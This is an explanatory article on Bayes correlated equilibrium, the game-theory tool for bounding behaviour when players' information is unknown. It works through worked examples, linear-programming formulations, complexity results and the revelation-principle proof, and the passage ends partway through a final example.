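# Bayes correlated equilibrium: analysing games with weak assumptions about what players know

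## What do game theorists usually assume about players' information, and why is that a problem?

Bayes correlated equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what others do. Economists use it when they know what people stand to gain or lose, but not what each person has privately learned. It lets them work out every pattern of behaviour that some private information could have produced. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, the economists who developed the idea, published the main papers from 2013 onwards.

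Most game theorists proceed differently. They begin by writing down exactly what every player knows, and derive behaviour from that.

### Two firms and an uncertain market

Two firms must each decide, at the same time and without consulting each other, whether to invest in a new market. Demand will be either good or bad, with equal probability. A firm that stays out earns nothing. A firm that invests gains 0.55 if demand is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and in either case it earns an extra 0.1 if the other firm invests too. Demand is the payoff state, meaning the uncertain fact on which the firms' payoffs depend. Bergemann and Morris (2019) base many of their illustrations in *Information Design* on a game of this kind.

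If the firms know only that the odds are even, neither invests. Investing alone brings an average of 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.225, and even a firm certain that its rival will invest expects −0.125 from investing.

Now suppose each firm commissions market research. Firm 1 cares what its own report shows, and because of the extra 0.1 it also cares whether firm 2 will invest. That depends on firm 2's report, on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's report, on what firm 2 believes firm 1 believes about firm 2's report, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this infinite regress for the theory's slow progress up to then. His example was two competitors setting prices, each unsure of the other's costs and finances and of how much the other knew about its own.

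Harsanyi avoided this problem by imagining a lottery held before play begins. The lottery determines everything uncertain, including what each player learns. Each player sees only their own part of the draw, which Harsanyi called the player's type and economists also call a signal, but everyone knows the odds of the whole lottery. Nobody then has to write out the chain of beliefs about beliefs, because any player can calculate as much of it as they like from those odds and their own signal.

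Suppose each firm's report is right with probability 0.8, and the two reports err independently. A firm with a good report puts the chance of good demand at 0.8, so its expected payoff from investing is 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.24, before any extra from the rival also investing. The rival has a good report too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the rival invests on a good report, the extra adds 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.068, for a total of 0.308. For a firm with a bad report, the expected payoff from investing is −0.658. So if each firm plans to invest on a good report and stay out on a bad one, neither can do better by changing its plan. These plans form a Bayes Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is best given their signal and the strategies of the others. It extends the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for games without private information, in which no player gains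 by changing strategy alone.

Both firms started from the same probabilities. This is the common prior assumption, under which people disagree about probabilities only because they have different information. The mathematician Robert Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defended it by arguing that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. He also granted that it was the one element of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach, and it has drawn much criticism.

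### The game and the information are separate things

In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) separate games such as the two-firm example into a basic game and an information structure. The basic game consists of the players, their possible actions, their payoffs for each combination of actions and payoff state, and the prior probabilities of the payoff states. The information structure consists of the signals each player might receive and, for each payoff state, the joint probabilities of those signals. The joint probabilities matter because two information structures can give every firm a report of the same accuracy and still differ in how often the reports agree.

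Holding the basic game fixed and varying only the information gives quite different behaviour:

| What the firms know | Each firm invests if demand is good | Each firm invests if demand is bad | Both invest if demand is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prior odds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate reports, each 80% accurate | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| One shared report, 80% accurate | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Demand itself | 100% | 0% | 100% |

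Each row describes a different outcome, meaning a joint probability distribution over payoff states and actions. An economist who knew the exact payoffs and odds could still predict anything from no investment to perfectly informed investment, depending on their guess about what each player knew.

### Common knowledge

The usual model also assumes common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class whose students each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may believe they are the only one who knows. If someone had announced the delay to the whole room, every student would also have known that the others knew.

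In the standard model, the information structure is common knowledge. Firm 1 may not know what firm 2's report showed, but it knows that firm 2 has a report, that the report is 80% accurate, that its errors are independent of the errors in firm 1's report, and that firm 2 knows the same things about firm 1. Aumann regarded this common knowledge as a tautology, because a "state of the world" in his model is a complete description, including which states each player can tell apart. If firm 1 were unsure how good firm 2's research was, the description would be incomplete, and the modeller should split that state into several so that the model includes this uncertainty.

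In principle this loses nothing, but in practice modellers stop splitting very early. They pick two signals, or normally distributed signals, and assume that the players and the analyst all know the resulting setup. Firm 1 might suspect that firm 2 has hired better researchers or has a copy of firm 1's report. A model with one 80% accurate report per firm can't represent either suspicion. How much this matters depends on how strongly such remote doubts affect behaviour, and one might hope that the effect is very small.

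### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that this hope can fail badly. The numbers below come from *Rubinstein's Proof* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the players are Lizzi and Joanna. Each chooses A or B. There are two payoff states, and the players want to choose the same action, the one that suits the state.

| | Both choose A | Both choose B | One chooses each |
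|---|---|---|---|
| State one (probability 0.51) | 2 each | 0 each | 0 for A, −4 for B |
| State two (probability 0.49) | 0 each | 2 each | 0 for A, −4 for B |

B is the risky action because a player who chooses it alone loses 4. If the payoff state were common knowledge, the game would have an equilibrium in which the players chose A in state one and B in state two and always earned 2.

But only Lizzi learns the state. In state one, no messages are sent. In state two, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms receipt, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has the same small probability of being lost, say 1%, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player sees on her screen how many messages her own computer has sent. On average, about a hundred messages are sent before one is lost. By then both players know that the state is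 two, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens more levels.

They choose A all the same. The argument runs upwards from the bottom.

1. In state one A can never do worse for Lizzi than B, so take it that she chooses A there.
2. Joanna, if no message has reached her, is about 99% sure that state one holds and that Lizzi is choosing A. Choosing A brings her about 1.98 at the least, while B brings about −3.94 at the most. She chooses A.
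3. Lizzi, if she has sent one message and had no reply, knows that state two holds. Either her message was lost or Joanna's confirmation was. The first possibility is slightly likelier, because a confirmation can only go astray if the message got through: the probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.4975. If the message was lost, Joanna is choosing A. So B brings Lizzi at best −4 × 0.5025 + 2 × 0.4975, or about −1.02, and A brings 0. She chooses A.
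4. Joanna, having sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, faces the same odds about her own last message, and for the same reason chooses A.

The same reasoning applies at every later message count. Each player thinks it a little more likely than not that her last message was lost, which would put the other player at an earlier stage, where, as already shown, that player chooses A. A more reliable network does not help, because the probability in step 3 is still just above one half even with a loss rate of one in a million. The players never coordinate on B, and their average payoff is 1.02, where common knowledge would have allowed 2.

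Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the same conclusion holds with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players, so it does not depend on computers that never stop replying. But it does not apply to every small error an analyst might make. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, worked out exactly how alike two information structures must be for equilibrium outcomes to be alike in every game. Their answer uses approximate common knowledge, a weakened form of common knowledge. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone does, and so on. It is approximate common knowledge if *p* is close to 1. Two information structures are close in the relevant sense if, with high probability, it is approximate common knowledge that the players'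 beliefs under one are close to their beliefs under the other. Lizzi and Joanna's case fails this test by a wide margin. Each always thinks it less than 50% likely that her last message arrived, so "state two holds" never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more, however many messages they exchange.

That is reassuring only if the analyst can check which case applies, and in most real situations nobody can. Market research sometimes leaves a paper trail, but one firm's beliefs about what the other firm's managers had read do not. As Bergemann and Morris (2013) put it in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, the information structure "is in the agents' minds" and need have no observable counterpart. So under the usual method, the analyst must specify the information structure precisely and treat it as common knowledge, even though it is the hardest part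 of the situation to observe and may be the part on which the prediction depends most.

### Chicken with a mediator

A way round the difficulty had been available since 1974, in a setting where payoffs are certain. In that year Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, and his 1987 paper illustrates it with the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to yield or to dare:

| | Column yields | Column dares |
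|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

(Row's payoff comes first.) The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and gets 7, while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each player independently yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3: both yield, only Row dares, or only Column dares. The mediator privately tells each player what to do, without revealing the other's instruction. The players are free to disobey, but neither expects to gain by it if the other obeys. If Row hears "dare", Column must have heard "yield", so daring brings Row 7 and yielding only 6. If Row hears "yield", Column is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so yielding brings Row an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. By symmetry,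 the same holds for Column. When both obey, each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No Nash equilibrium, and no lottery over Nash equilibria, gives both players that much.

The mediator must give each player their recommendation privately. If both players heard the chosen cell, then whenever it was "both yield", each would be sure that the other would yield and would dare instead, to get 7 rather than 6.

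A correlated equilibrium is any probability distribution over action combinations that passes this obedience test, which consists of a few linear inequalities. In Chicken, Row is willing to obey "yield" only if the probability of "only Column dares" is at least half that of "both yield", and to obey "dare" only if the probability of "only Row dares" is at least twice that of "both dare". The same two conditions apply to Column, with the roles swapped. By contrast, finding Nash equilibria generally means solving for everyone's strategies at once.

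A correlated equilibrium does not require an actual mediator. Aumann proved that if the players share a prior and each always does what is best given their own information, the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium, whatever that information is. He also proved the converse, that every correlated equilibrium can arise this way from some information. An outsider who does not know whether the players watched the weather, overheard a rumour or noticed who arrived first can still use the inequalities to show, for instance, that the two players' expected payoffs in Chicken average at most 5.25. The distribution that reaches this maximum puts probability 1/2 on "both yield" and 1/4 on each of the two outcomes where only one player dares.

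An analyst can make this firm prediction about Chicken while assuming almost nothing about what the players have seen. But the payoffs in Chicken are known, so a private signal can only be a clue to what the other player will do. The two firms don't know demand, which determines whether investing is profitable, so a signal also gives them information about demand. What can an analyst say about their behaviour while leaving the information structure open?

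## What is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, and how is one computed?

Suppose the mediator from the game of Chicken now advises the two firms and knows whether demand is good or bad. The mediator privately tells each firm to invest or to stay out, with probabilities that may depend on demand. Each firm can therefore learn about both demand and its rival from its recommendation. A Bayes correlated equilibrium, or BCE, is any outcome that such a mediator could produce with both firms willing to follow their recommendations.

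This mediator, like Aumann's, doesn't have to exist. Bergemann and Morris proved that the BCEs are exactly the outcomes that some private information could produce in Bayes Nash equilibrium. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes only that the players know the prior odds, and allows that they may know much more.

### Consistency and obedience

An analyst can set out an outcome as a table, with one entry for each combination of payoff state and actions. When each firm has its own 80% accurate report and invests if the report is good, the table looks like this:

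| | Both invest | Only firm 1 invests | Only firm 2 invests | Neither invests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good demand | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Bad demand | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

To be a BCE, a table has to meet two conditions, which Oyama (2023), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, calls consistency and obedience. Write *ν*(*a*, *θ*) for the probability that the payoff state is *θ* and the players take the combination of actions *a*, and *μ*(*θ*) for the prior probability of *θ*. Consistency is the requirement that

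Σ *ν*(*a*, *θ*) = *μ*(*θ*) for every payoff state *θ*,

where the sum runs over all action combinations. In words, the entries for each state must add up to the prior probability of that state. Here each row must total 0.5. The mediator can influence what the firms do when demand is bad, but not how often it is bad.

Obedience concerns the players' incentives. Write *aᵢ* for the action recommended to player *i*, *bᵢ* for some other action open to that player, *a₋ᵢ* for everyone else's actions and *uᵢ* for player *i*'s payoff. The requirement is that

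Σ *ν*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) × [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the payoff states and the other players' actions. In words: take all the cases in which player *i* hears the recommendation *aᵢ*, work out in each how much better off the player is obeying than switching to *bᵢ*, and weight each difference by the probability of the case. The total must not be negative. There is one such inequality for every player, every recommendation and every alternative to it, which makes four for the two firms.

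In the table above, firm 1 hears "invest" in four of the eight cases. Staying out would bring it nothing, so its advantage from obeying is just what investing pays:

0.32 × 0.65 + 0.08 × 0.55 + 0.02 × (−0.9) + 0.08 × (−1) = 0.154.

If firm 1 disobeyed "stay out" and invested, the same sum over the other four cases would be −0.329. Firm 1 therefore obeys both recommendations, and by symmetry so does firm 2, so the table is a BCE.

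A real firm would probably ask how likely good demand is now that it has heard "invest". Bergemann and Morris explain why the inequality doesn't need these conditional probabilities. To get them, the firm would divide every term by the overall chance of hearing "invest", and dividing by a positive number can't change whether a sum is negative. The 0.154 is the 0.308 that a firm with a good report expects to earn, multiplied by the one-half chance of getting a good report.

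An outcome in which both firms invest regardless of demand satisfies the consistency condition but not obedience, because each firm would lose 0.125 on average by following its instructions. No private information could lead rational firms with these payoffs to behave that way.

If there is only one payoff state, consistency only requires that the probabilities add up to one, and obedience is Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium. Shaddin Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (2017) suggests a way to see the general case as a correlated equilibrium too, by treating nature as an extra player who chooses the payoff state. This player gets the same payoff whatever happens, and so will obey any instruction, but must choose each state with its prior probability.

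### Finding the extremes with a linear program

In both conditions, each unknown probability is multiplied by a known number, and the results are added. Nash equilibrium lacks this convenient property because the players randomise independently, so the probability that both invest is the product of two unknowns.

Most of what an analyst wants to predict is linear in the same way. Let *V*(*a*, *θ*) be any quantity that depends on the actions and the state, such as the number of firms investing, their joint profit, or a variable that equals 1 if both invest in a bad market and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the sum of *V*(*a*, *θ*) × *ν*(*a*, *θ*) over the whole table. The highest value consistent with the payoffs and the prior is therefore the answer to this problem:

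Choose the numbers *ν*(*a*, *θ*) to maximise Σ *V*(*a*, *θ*) × *ν*(*a*, *θ*), subject to

1. consistency, for every payoff state;
2. obedience, for every player, recommendation and alternative action;
3. *ν*(*a*, *θ*) ≥ 0, for every entry in the table.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. Minimising instead of maximising gives the lowest possible value. Every value in between is possible too, because a weighted average of two tables that satisfy the conditions also satisfies them. So the prediction for any expected quantity is an interval, and two linear programs find its ends.

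An analyst can also bound quantities that are not simple sums over the table, but has to adapt the program to find their bounds over the set of BCEs. For example, the chance that demand is good *given that both firms have invested* is a ratio of two such sums, and a variance involves the square of one.

### One firm

With a single firm, which gets 0.55 or −1 from investing, the program is small enough to solve by hand. Let *p*(G) and *p*(B) be the probabilities that the firm invests when demand is good and when it is bad. Obedience to "invest" requires

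½ × *p*(G) × 0.55 − ½ × *p*(B) × 1 ≥ 0, or *p*(B) ≤ 0.55 × *p*(G).

Obedience to "stay out" then follows automatically. A firm that invested whatever it heard would lose 0.225 on average, so if investing after "invest" doesn't lose money, investing after "stay out" must lose money.

Since *p*(G) can't exceed 1, *p*(B) can't exceed 0.55. The firm's overall probability of investing, ½*p*(G) + ½*p*(B), is therefore at most ½ × (1 + 0.55) = 0.775. The lowest value is zero, which occurs if the firm knows nothing beyond the prior. If the firm knows demand exactly, it invests half the time. An analyst who looked only at these two cases might well conclude that the maximum is 50%.

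A report produces the 77.5% if it is always favourable when demand is good and favourable 55% of the time when demand is bad. An unfavourable report therefore proves that demand is bad. After a favourable report, the firm puts the chance of good demand at 0.5/0.775, or about 65%, and exactly breaks even by investing. If the report were favourable any more often when demand is bad, the firm would no longer invest after seeing a favourable one.

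We can derive the 0.775 limit by giving suitable weights to the obedience inequality and the constraint *p*(G) ≤ 1, then adding them to get an upper bound on investment. Every linear program has a dual problem, whose solution is the set of weights that gives the lowest such bound. For a problem like this one, that bound equals the highest achievable value. Software usually reports the weights along with the answer, so anyone can check the bound by adding up the weighted constraints, without solving the problem again.

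### Two firms

With the second firm back in the game, each firm's payoff from investing changes by *e* if the other invests too. In the original example, *e* was 0.1. A negative *e* would describe firms that take customers from each other. We want to find the largest expected number of investing firms.

The table has eight entries, but symmetry reduces the work. If some BCE treats the firms differently, then so does its mirror image with the names swapped, and the average of the two is a symmetric BCE with the same expected number of investors. So let *p*(G) and *p*(B) now be the probabilities that each firm invests in the two states, and *r*(G) and *r*(B) the probabilities that both do. The expected number of investors is *p*(G) + *p*(B). Obedience to "invest", multiplied through by two, becomes

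0.55 × *p*(G) − *p*(B) + *e* × [*r*(G) + *r*(B)] ≥ 0.

Obedience to "stay out" again follows, as Oyama shows, provided that *e* is below 0.225. For both values of *e* considered here, the best outcome has both firms always investing in a good market, so *p*(G) and *r*(G) are 1 and the condition simplifies to

*p*(B) ≤ 0.55 + *e* + *e* × *r*(B).

We still have to decide how often the firms should invest together in a bad market. If *e* = 0.1, investing together relaxes the condition, so *r*(B) should be as large as possible, which means equal to *p*(B). This gives *p*(B) = 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72. If *e* = −0.1, investing together tightens the condition, so *r*(B) should be zero, which gives *p*(B) = 0.45. In a bad market, firm 1 then invests alone 45% of the time, firm 2 invests alone 45%, and neither invests in the remaining 10%.

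| Extra payoff *e* if both invest | Each firm invests in a bad market | Both invest in a bad market | Largest expected number of investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 72% | 1.72 |
| 0 | 55% | anything from 10% to 55% | 1.55 |
| −0.1 | 45% | 0% | 1.45 |

The rule for *e* = −0.1 requires that the two firms never invest together in a bad market. This is possible only if each invests there at most half the time, so 0.55 + *e* must be at most 0.5, which means a penalty of at least 0.05. With a smaller penalty, such as *e* = −0.02, each firm invests in a bad market about 53% of the time, and both invest about 6% of the time. These conditions are from Oyama's slides. Bergemann and Morris reverse the inequality in their 2019 survey, which would make the probability that neither firm invests −0.06 when *e* = −0.02.

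### Public and private signals

With *e* = 0.1, both firms always receive the same recommendation, so a single public announcement would work equally well. A firm told to invest knows that the other will invest too, which makes it willing to accept a greater chance that demand is bad. If the mediator drew the two recommendations independently in bad markets, the firms would sometimes invest alone, and the highest probability with which each could invest in a bad market would fall from 72% to about 70%.

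With *e* = −0.1, the recommendations have to be private. When a firm is told to invest, either demand is good and its rival is investing, or demand is bad and its rival is staying out. If it overheard that its rival was staying out, it would know that demand was bad and refuse to invest. Public announcements can get both firms to invest in at most 41% of bad markets, compared with 45% for each firm under private recommendations.

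In both cases the aim was only to raise total investment, and whether the firms acted together mattered because it affected their incentives. Bergemann and Morris distinguish this from cases where the government cares directly about whether firms act together. For example, a government might want at least one firm to invest. With *e* = 0.1, it can guarantee this by recommending investment to both firms in a good market and to one firm, chosen at random, in a bad one. A firm told to invest then puts the chance of good demand at two thirds and expects to gain 0.1. With public announcements, the government could get at least one firm to invest only 86% of the time. So in the same game, public signals can be best for raising total investment even though private signals are better for ensuring that at least one firm invests.

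The advantage of private signals can be larger than this. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) gives an example in which two drivers choose among three roads. One road always costs slightly under 1.2. Another costs 2, and the third is free for a single driver but costs each driver 1 if both use it. The drivers don't know which of these last two roads is which. If both find out, they both take the road that is free for a single driver, and their costs total 2. The total is also 2 if neither finds out. The best public announcement, a hint that is right 80% of the time, reduces the total to about 1.6. But if only one driver finds out, that driver travels free and the other takes the road with the fixed cost of slightly under 1.2, so the total is about 1.2.

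In problems of this kind, a sender who can message each player privately can never do worse than one limited to public announcements. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a sender with a private channel to each player can reproduce any scheme possible with other arrangements of channels. For example, the sender can reproduce a public announcement by sending every player the same message. The linear program covers both private and public communication because it allows any pattern of recommendations.

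### When the mediator is real

Bergemann and Morris call whoever chooses the players' information an information designer. Sometimes the designer is a real person, such as an official deciding which market statistics to publish. For an analyst who only wants bounds, the designer is a metaphor for the search through all the information that players might have. Both use the same linear program. Its maximum is the best result a real designer could achieve, and for the analyst it is an upper bound on the outcome being studied.

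The public announcement for *e* = 0.1 can lead both firms to invest in 72% of bad markets. A firm that hears "invest" puts the chance of good demand at about 58%. If it expects its rival to invest, it just breaks even by investing. If it expects its rival to stay out, it would lose about 0.1 by investing, so it stays out too. The same announcement therefore has a second equilibrium in which both firms ignore it and never invest, so the official could publish exactly the information that the program prescribes and get no investment.

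Whitmeyer (2026) proved in *What it is to Obey* that a designer can safely consider only obedient recommendations, in every game with an uncertain payoff state, if and only if she assumes that the players will settle on the equilibrium she likes best. If she gives any weight to worse equilibria, she does better in some games by telling the players more than what to do. In Whitmeyer's construction, recommendations alone leave each player unsure of their role, which lets them coordinate on the wrong actions. Telling them their roles as well leaves only the equilibrium the designer wants.

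For the analyst, though, the bounds remain correct. The set of BCEs includes the outcomes of every equilibrium under every information structure, so 1.72 is the most investment that could occur and zero is the least. But the analyst can't conclude that firms with a particular kind of information will end up near the top of the range.

### How hard is the computation?

The program needs one variable for each entry in the table. With *n* players, *k* actions each and *s* payoff states, that makes *s* × *kⁿ* variables. There are only *s* consistency equations and *n* × *k* × (*k* − 1) obedience inequalities. With two actions and two states, the numbers grow like this:

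| Firms | Variables | Obedience inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 20 |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion | 60 |

Adding actions enlarges the program less than adding players does. Two sellers who each choose among 100 prices, with 50 possible levels of demand, give a large but ordinary linear program with 500,000 variables and 19,800 obedience inequalities. If prices can vary continuously, the analyst has to approximate them with a grid like this or derive the extremes mathematically.

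Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it has a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Finding the best BCE is tractable in this sense for any game whose payoffs are listed in full, because that list is as long as the table of unknowns.

Assuming more about the players' information can make the calculation harder. Suppose the analyst is sure that all the players have seen the same news, and wants to find the best outcome that public signals allow. Dughmi reports that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even with two players whose interests are directly opposed. With private signals, each signal can stand for the action it leads to, so the whole problem can be written as a single set of linear inequalities.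 But after a public signal, the players may randomise in equilibrium, so signals no longer correspond to actions and this simplification fails.

Having many players also makes a BCE harder to compute. A game with thousands of drivers has far too many action combinations to list, but a short formula can describe it by giving the delay on each road as a function of how many drivers use it. *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) gives polynomial-time algorithms that find a correlated equilibrium in many games with such short descriptions. An analyst can also use them to find a BCE, by averaging the payoffs over the states and having the players follow the same correlated equilibrium of the averaged game in every state.

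But we learn little about the range of possible behaviour from a single BCE. To bound that range, we need the best and worst BCE, which are much harder to find. Zhou and colleagues note that, even with a single payoff state, finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in several classes of game with short descriptions. These include general congestion games, in which players choose among routes or other sets of shared resources. According to *Finding any nontrivial coarse correlated equilibrium is hard*, in games with short descriptions it can even be NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose total payoff is any better than the lowest possible. This result applies to correlated equilibrium and to a weaker version in which players decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendations.

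Games with more structure are easier to solve. If thirty firms are identical and only the number that invest matters, the analyst can replace the 2.1 billion variables with 62, one for each state and number of investors from 0 to 30. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2024), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, extend this idea to players of a few kinds, such as commuters grouped by origin and destination. With few kinds and few actions, their program for the best private signals has polynomial size. They also allow groups of players to disobey together, which the obedience condition for a BCE does not cover. The problem stays tractable if the groups are small, but becomes NP-hard if there is no fixed limit on their size.

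Zhou and colleagues studied congestion games in which each player picks a single resource, such as a road or a district to drive a taxi in. With a small, fixed number of resources, they can compute the best private signals in polynomial time, even with many players. Their method tracks what each player believes about the others instead of the full table. The dual has few variables but an enormous number of constraints, and they showed that with many resources it is NP-hard even to check whether a proposed set of weights satisfies them all. This rules out the usual fast way to solve such programs, but leaves open whether another exists.

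In October 2026, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues showed in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that finding even one correlated equilibrium can be hard. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithms need each player to have a reasonably short list of actions. In the games that Anagnostides and colleagues study, no such list exists, because an action is a point in a space with many dimensions, such as a division of a budget among hundreds of projects. They proved that if the answer has to be a list of action combinations of manageable length, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method. For one class of games, their result at moderate levels of accuracy assumes a conjecture in complexity theory. OpenAI recently announced a proof of that conjecture, but Anagnostides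 and colleagues do not treat it as established until human experts have verified it. Since a correlated equilibrium is a BCE with one payoff state, the same difficulty applies to BCE. The linear inequalities that make BCE so convenient for two firms still apply in these games, but there are too many to write down.

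## Why does this one set cover every possible information structure?

The linear program for the two firms has no signals in it, only the probabilities of states and actions. Yet its bounds hold for every kind of market research, rumour or spying that the firms might have. The reason is a theorem that Bergemann and Morris proved in 2016:

An outcome is a BCE if and only if some information structure has a Bayes Nash equilibrium that produces it.

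The "only if" direction makes the bounds safe, because no information structure can lead to an outcome outside the set. The bounds are also tight by the "if" direction, because every outcome in the set arises under some information structure. The proof below follows Oyama and covers the simplest case, where the analyst is sure only that the players know the prior.

### From equilibrium to BCE

Take a single firm, which gains 0.55 by investing if demand is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Suppose it buys a report with three possible grades:

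| Grade | Probability if demand is good | Probability if demand is bad | Chance of good demand, given the grade | Expected payoff from investing × probability of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 10% | 83% | 0.0875 |
| Fair | 40% | 20% | 67% | 0.0100 |
| Weak | 10% | 70% | 12.5% | −0.3225 |

The firm invests after a strong or a fair report, so it invests in 90% of good markets and 30% of bad ones. The obedience sum for "invest" is 0.45 × 0.55 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.0975, which is the total of the first two entries in the last column. Neither entry is negative, so the sum can't be negative. In general, if an action is best after each of several signals, it is also best for someone who knows only that one of those signals arrived.

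The proof applies this averaging to any number of players and signals.

1. Write *π*(*t*, *θ*) for the probability that the state is *θ* and the players receive the combination of signals *t*. Write *σᵢ*(*aᵢ* | *tᵢ*) for the probability that player *i* takes action *aᵢ* after signal *tᵢ*. Each player acts on their own signal alone, so the equilibrium produces the outcome

   *ν*(*a*, *θ*) = Σ *π*(*t*, *θ*) × *σ*₁(*a*₁ | *t*₁) × … × *σₙ*(*aₙ* | *tₙ*),

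   where the sum runs over all combinations of signals.
2. Add this up over all action combinations. Every player does something after every signal, so the *σ* terms add up to one and only Σ *π*(*t*, *θ*) remains. That is the prior probability of *θ*, so the outcome is consistent.
3. Now pick an action *aᵢ* and an alternative *bᵢ*. In equilibrium, after any signal that ever leads player *i* to take *aᵢ*, the expected payoff from *aᵢ* is at least as high as the expected payoff from *bᵢ*.
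4. Multiply each of these inequalities by the probability that player *i* receives the signal and then takes *aᵢ*. Then add them up over all the player's signals.
5. By the formula in step 1, the total is the obedience inequality for *aᵢ* against *bᵢ*. Every inequality that went into it holds, so the total holds too.

### From BCE to equilibrium

For the converse, we start with a BCE and find information that would produce it. The simplest choice is to use the recommendations as signals. Player *i*'s possible signals are the actions that the BCE sometimes recommends to player *i*, and the joint probabilities of signals and states are those in the BCE's table. These probabilities fit the prior because the BCE satisfies consistency.

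Suppose each player takes the action named by their signal. This produces the original table, so we only have to check that no player gains by deviating. If the others follow their signals, then for a player with signal *aᵢ*, the expected payoff from *aᵢ* minus that from any other action *bᵢ* is the obedience sum divided by the probability of receiving that signal. Obedience makes this difference zero or positive, so following the signal is a best response. The same is true for every player, so the strategies form a Bayes Nash equilibrium.

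Economists call this kind of argument a revelation principle. It means that no player needs more signals than they have actions. Applying both halves of the proof to the three-grade report turns it into a two-grade report, which reads "invest" in 90% of good markets and 30% of bad ones, and "stay out" otherwise. The firm behaves as before and earns the same on average, but after "invest" it now puts the chance of good demand at 75%, rather than 83% or 67%. So an analyst who knew the outcome exactly still wouldn't know what the firm had believed.

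The report that leads one firm to invest as often as possible has the same form. The firm receives the signal "invest" in every good market and in 55% of bad ones, and "stay out" in the rest. After "stay out", the firm is sure that demand is bad. After "invest", it puts the chance of good demand at 64.5% and would just break even by investing, so investing and staying out are both best responses. The theorem requires only that some equilibrium produces the outcome. If the signal were "invest" in 54% of bad markets, the firm would strictly prefer to follow it.

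In the best outcome with *e* = −0.1, the two firms never both invest in a bad market. They can achieve this in a Bayes Nash equilibrium, where they act separately, because their signals are correlated so that at most one firm receives "invest" in a bad market. A firm that receives "invest" puts the chance of good demand at 69%. It expects a payoff of 0.45 if demand is good, since its rival will invest too, and −1 if demand is bad, so it breaks even on average. Neither firm has to coordinate with the other or know what signal the other received.

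### Players who certainly know something

An analyst often knows a little about the players' information, for example that each firm knows its own costs or has read a published forecast. The analyst treats this as the players' minimum information and allows that they may know more.

Bergemann and Morris call any information structure that adds signals to the original one an expansion of it. Koh (2022), in *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure*, sets out the definition. If *π*(*t* | *θ*) is the probability of the original signals *t* in state *θ*, and *t′* stands for the extra signals, then in an expansion the probability of receiving both is

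*π*(*t* | *θ*) × *λ*(*t′* | *t*, *θ*),

where *λ* can be any rule for generating the extra signals. They can depend on the state and on everyone's original signals, so a firm might learn something about demand, about its rival's report, or about both. But every player keeps their original signal, and its probabilities stay the same.

A BCE with minimum information is a table *ν*(*a*, *t*, *θ*) that also records the original signals. Consistency now requires that, for each *t* and *θ*, the entries add up to the joint probability of those signals and that state. Obedience becomes

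Σ *ν*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *tᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*, *θ*) × [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states, the other players' actions and the other players' signals. Player *i*'s own signal *tᵢ* stays fixed, so there is a separate inequality for each signal that player *i* might have. By the general form of the theorem, these tables are exactly what Bayes Nash equilibrium can produce in all the expansions of the minimum information. The proof is the same, except that the averaging runs only over the extra signals, and in the converse the recommendation is the extra signal.

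To see the difference, suppose we know that our single firm has its own report, which is 80% accurate. What is the most it could invest?

- After a good report it would invest anyway, so it can invest every time.
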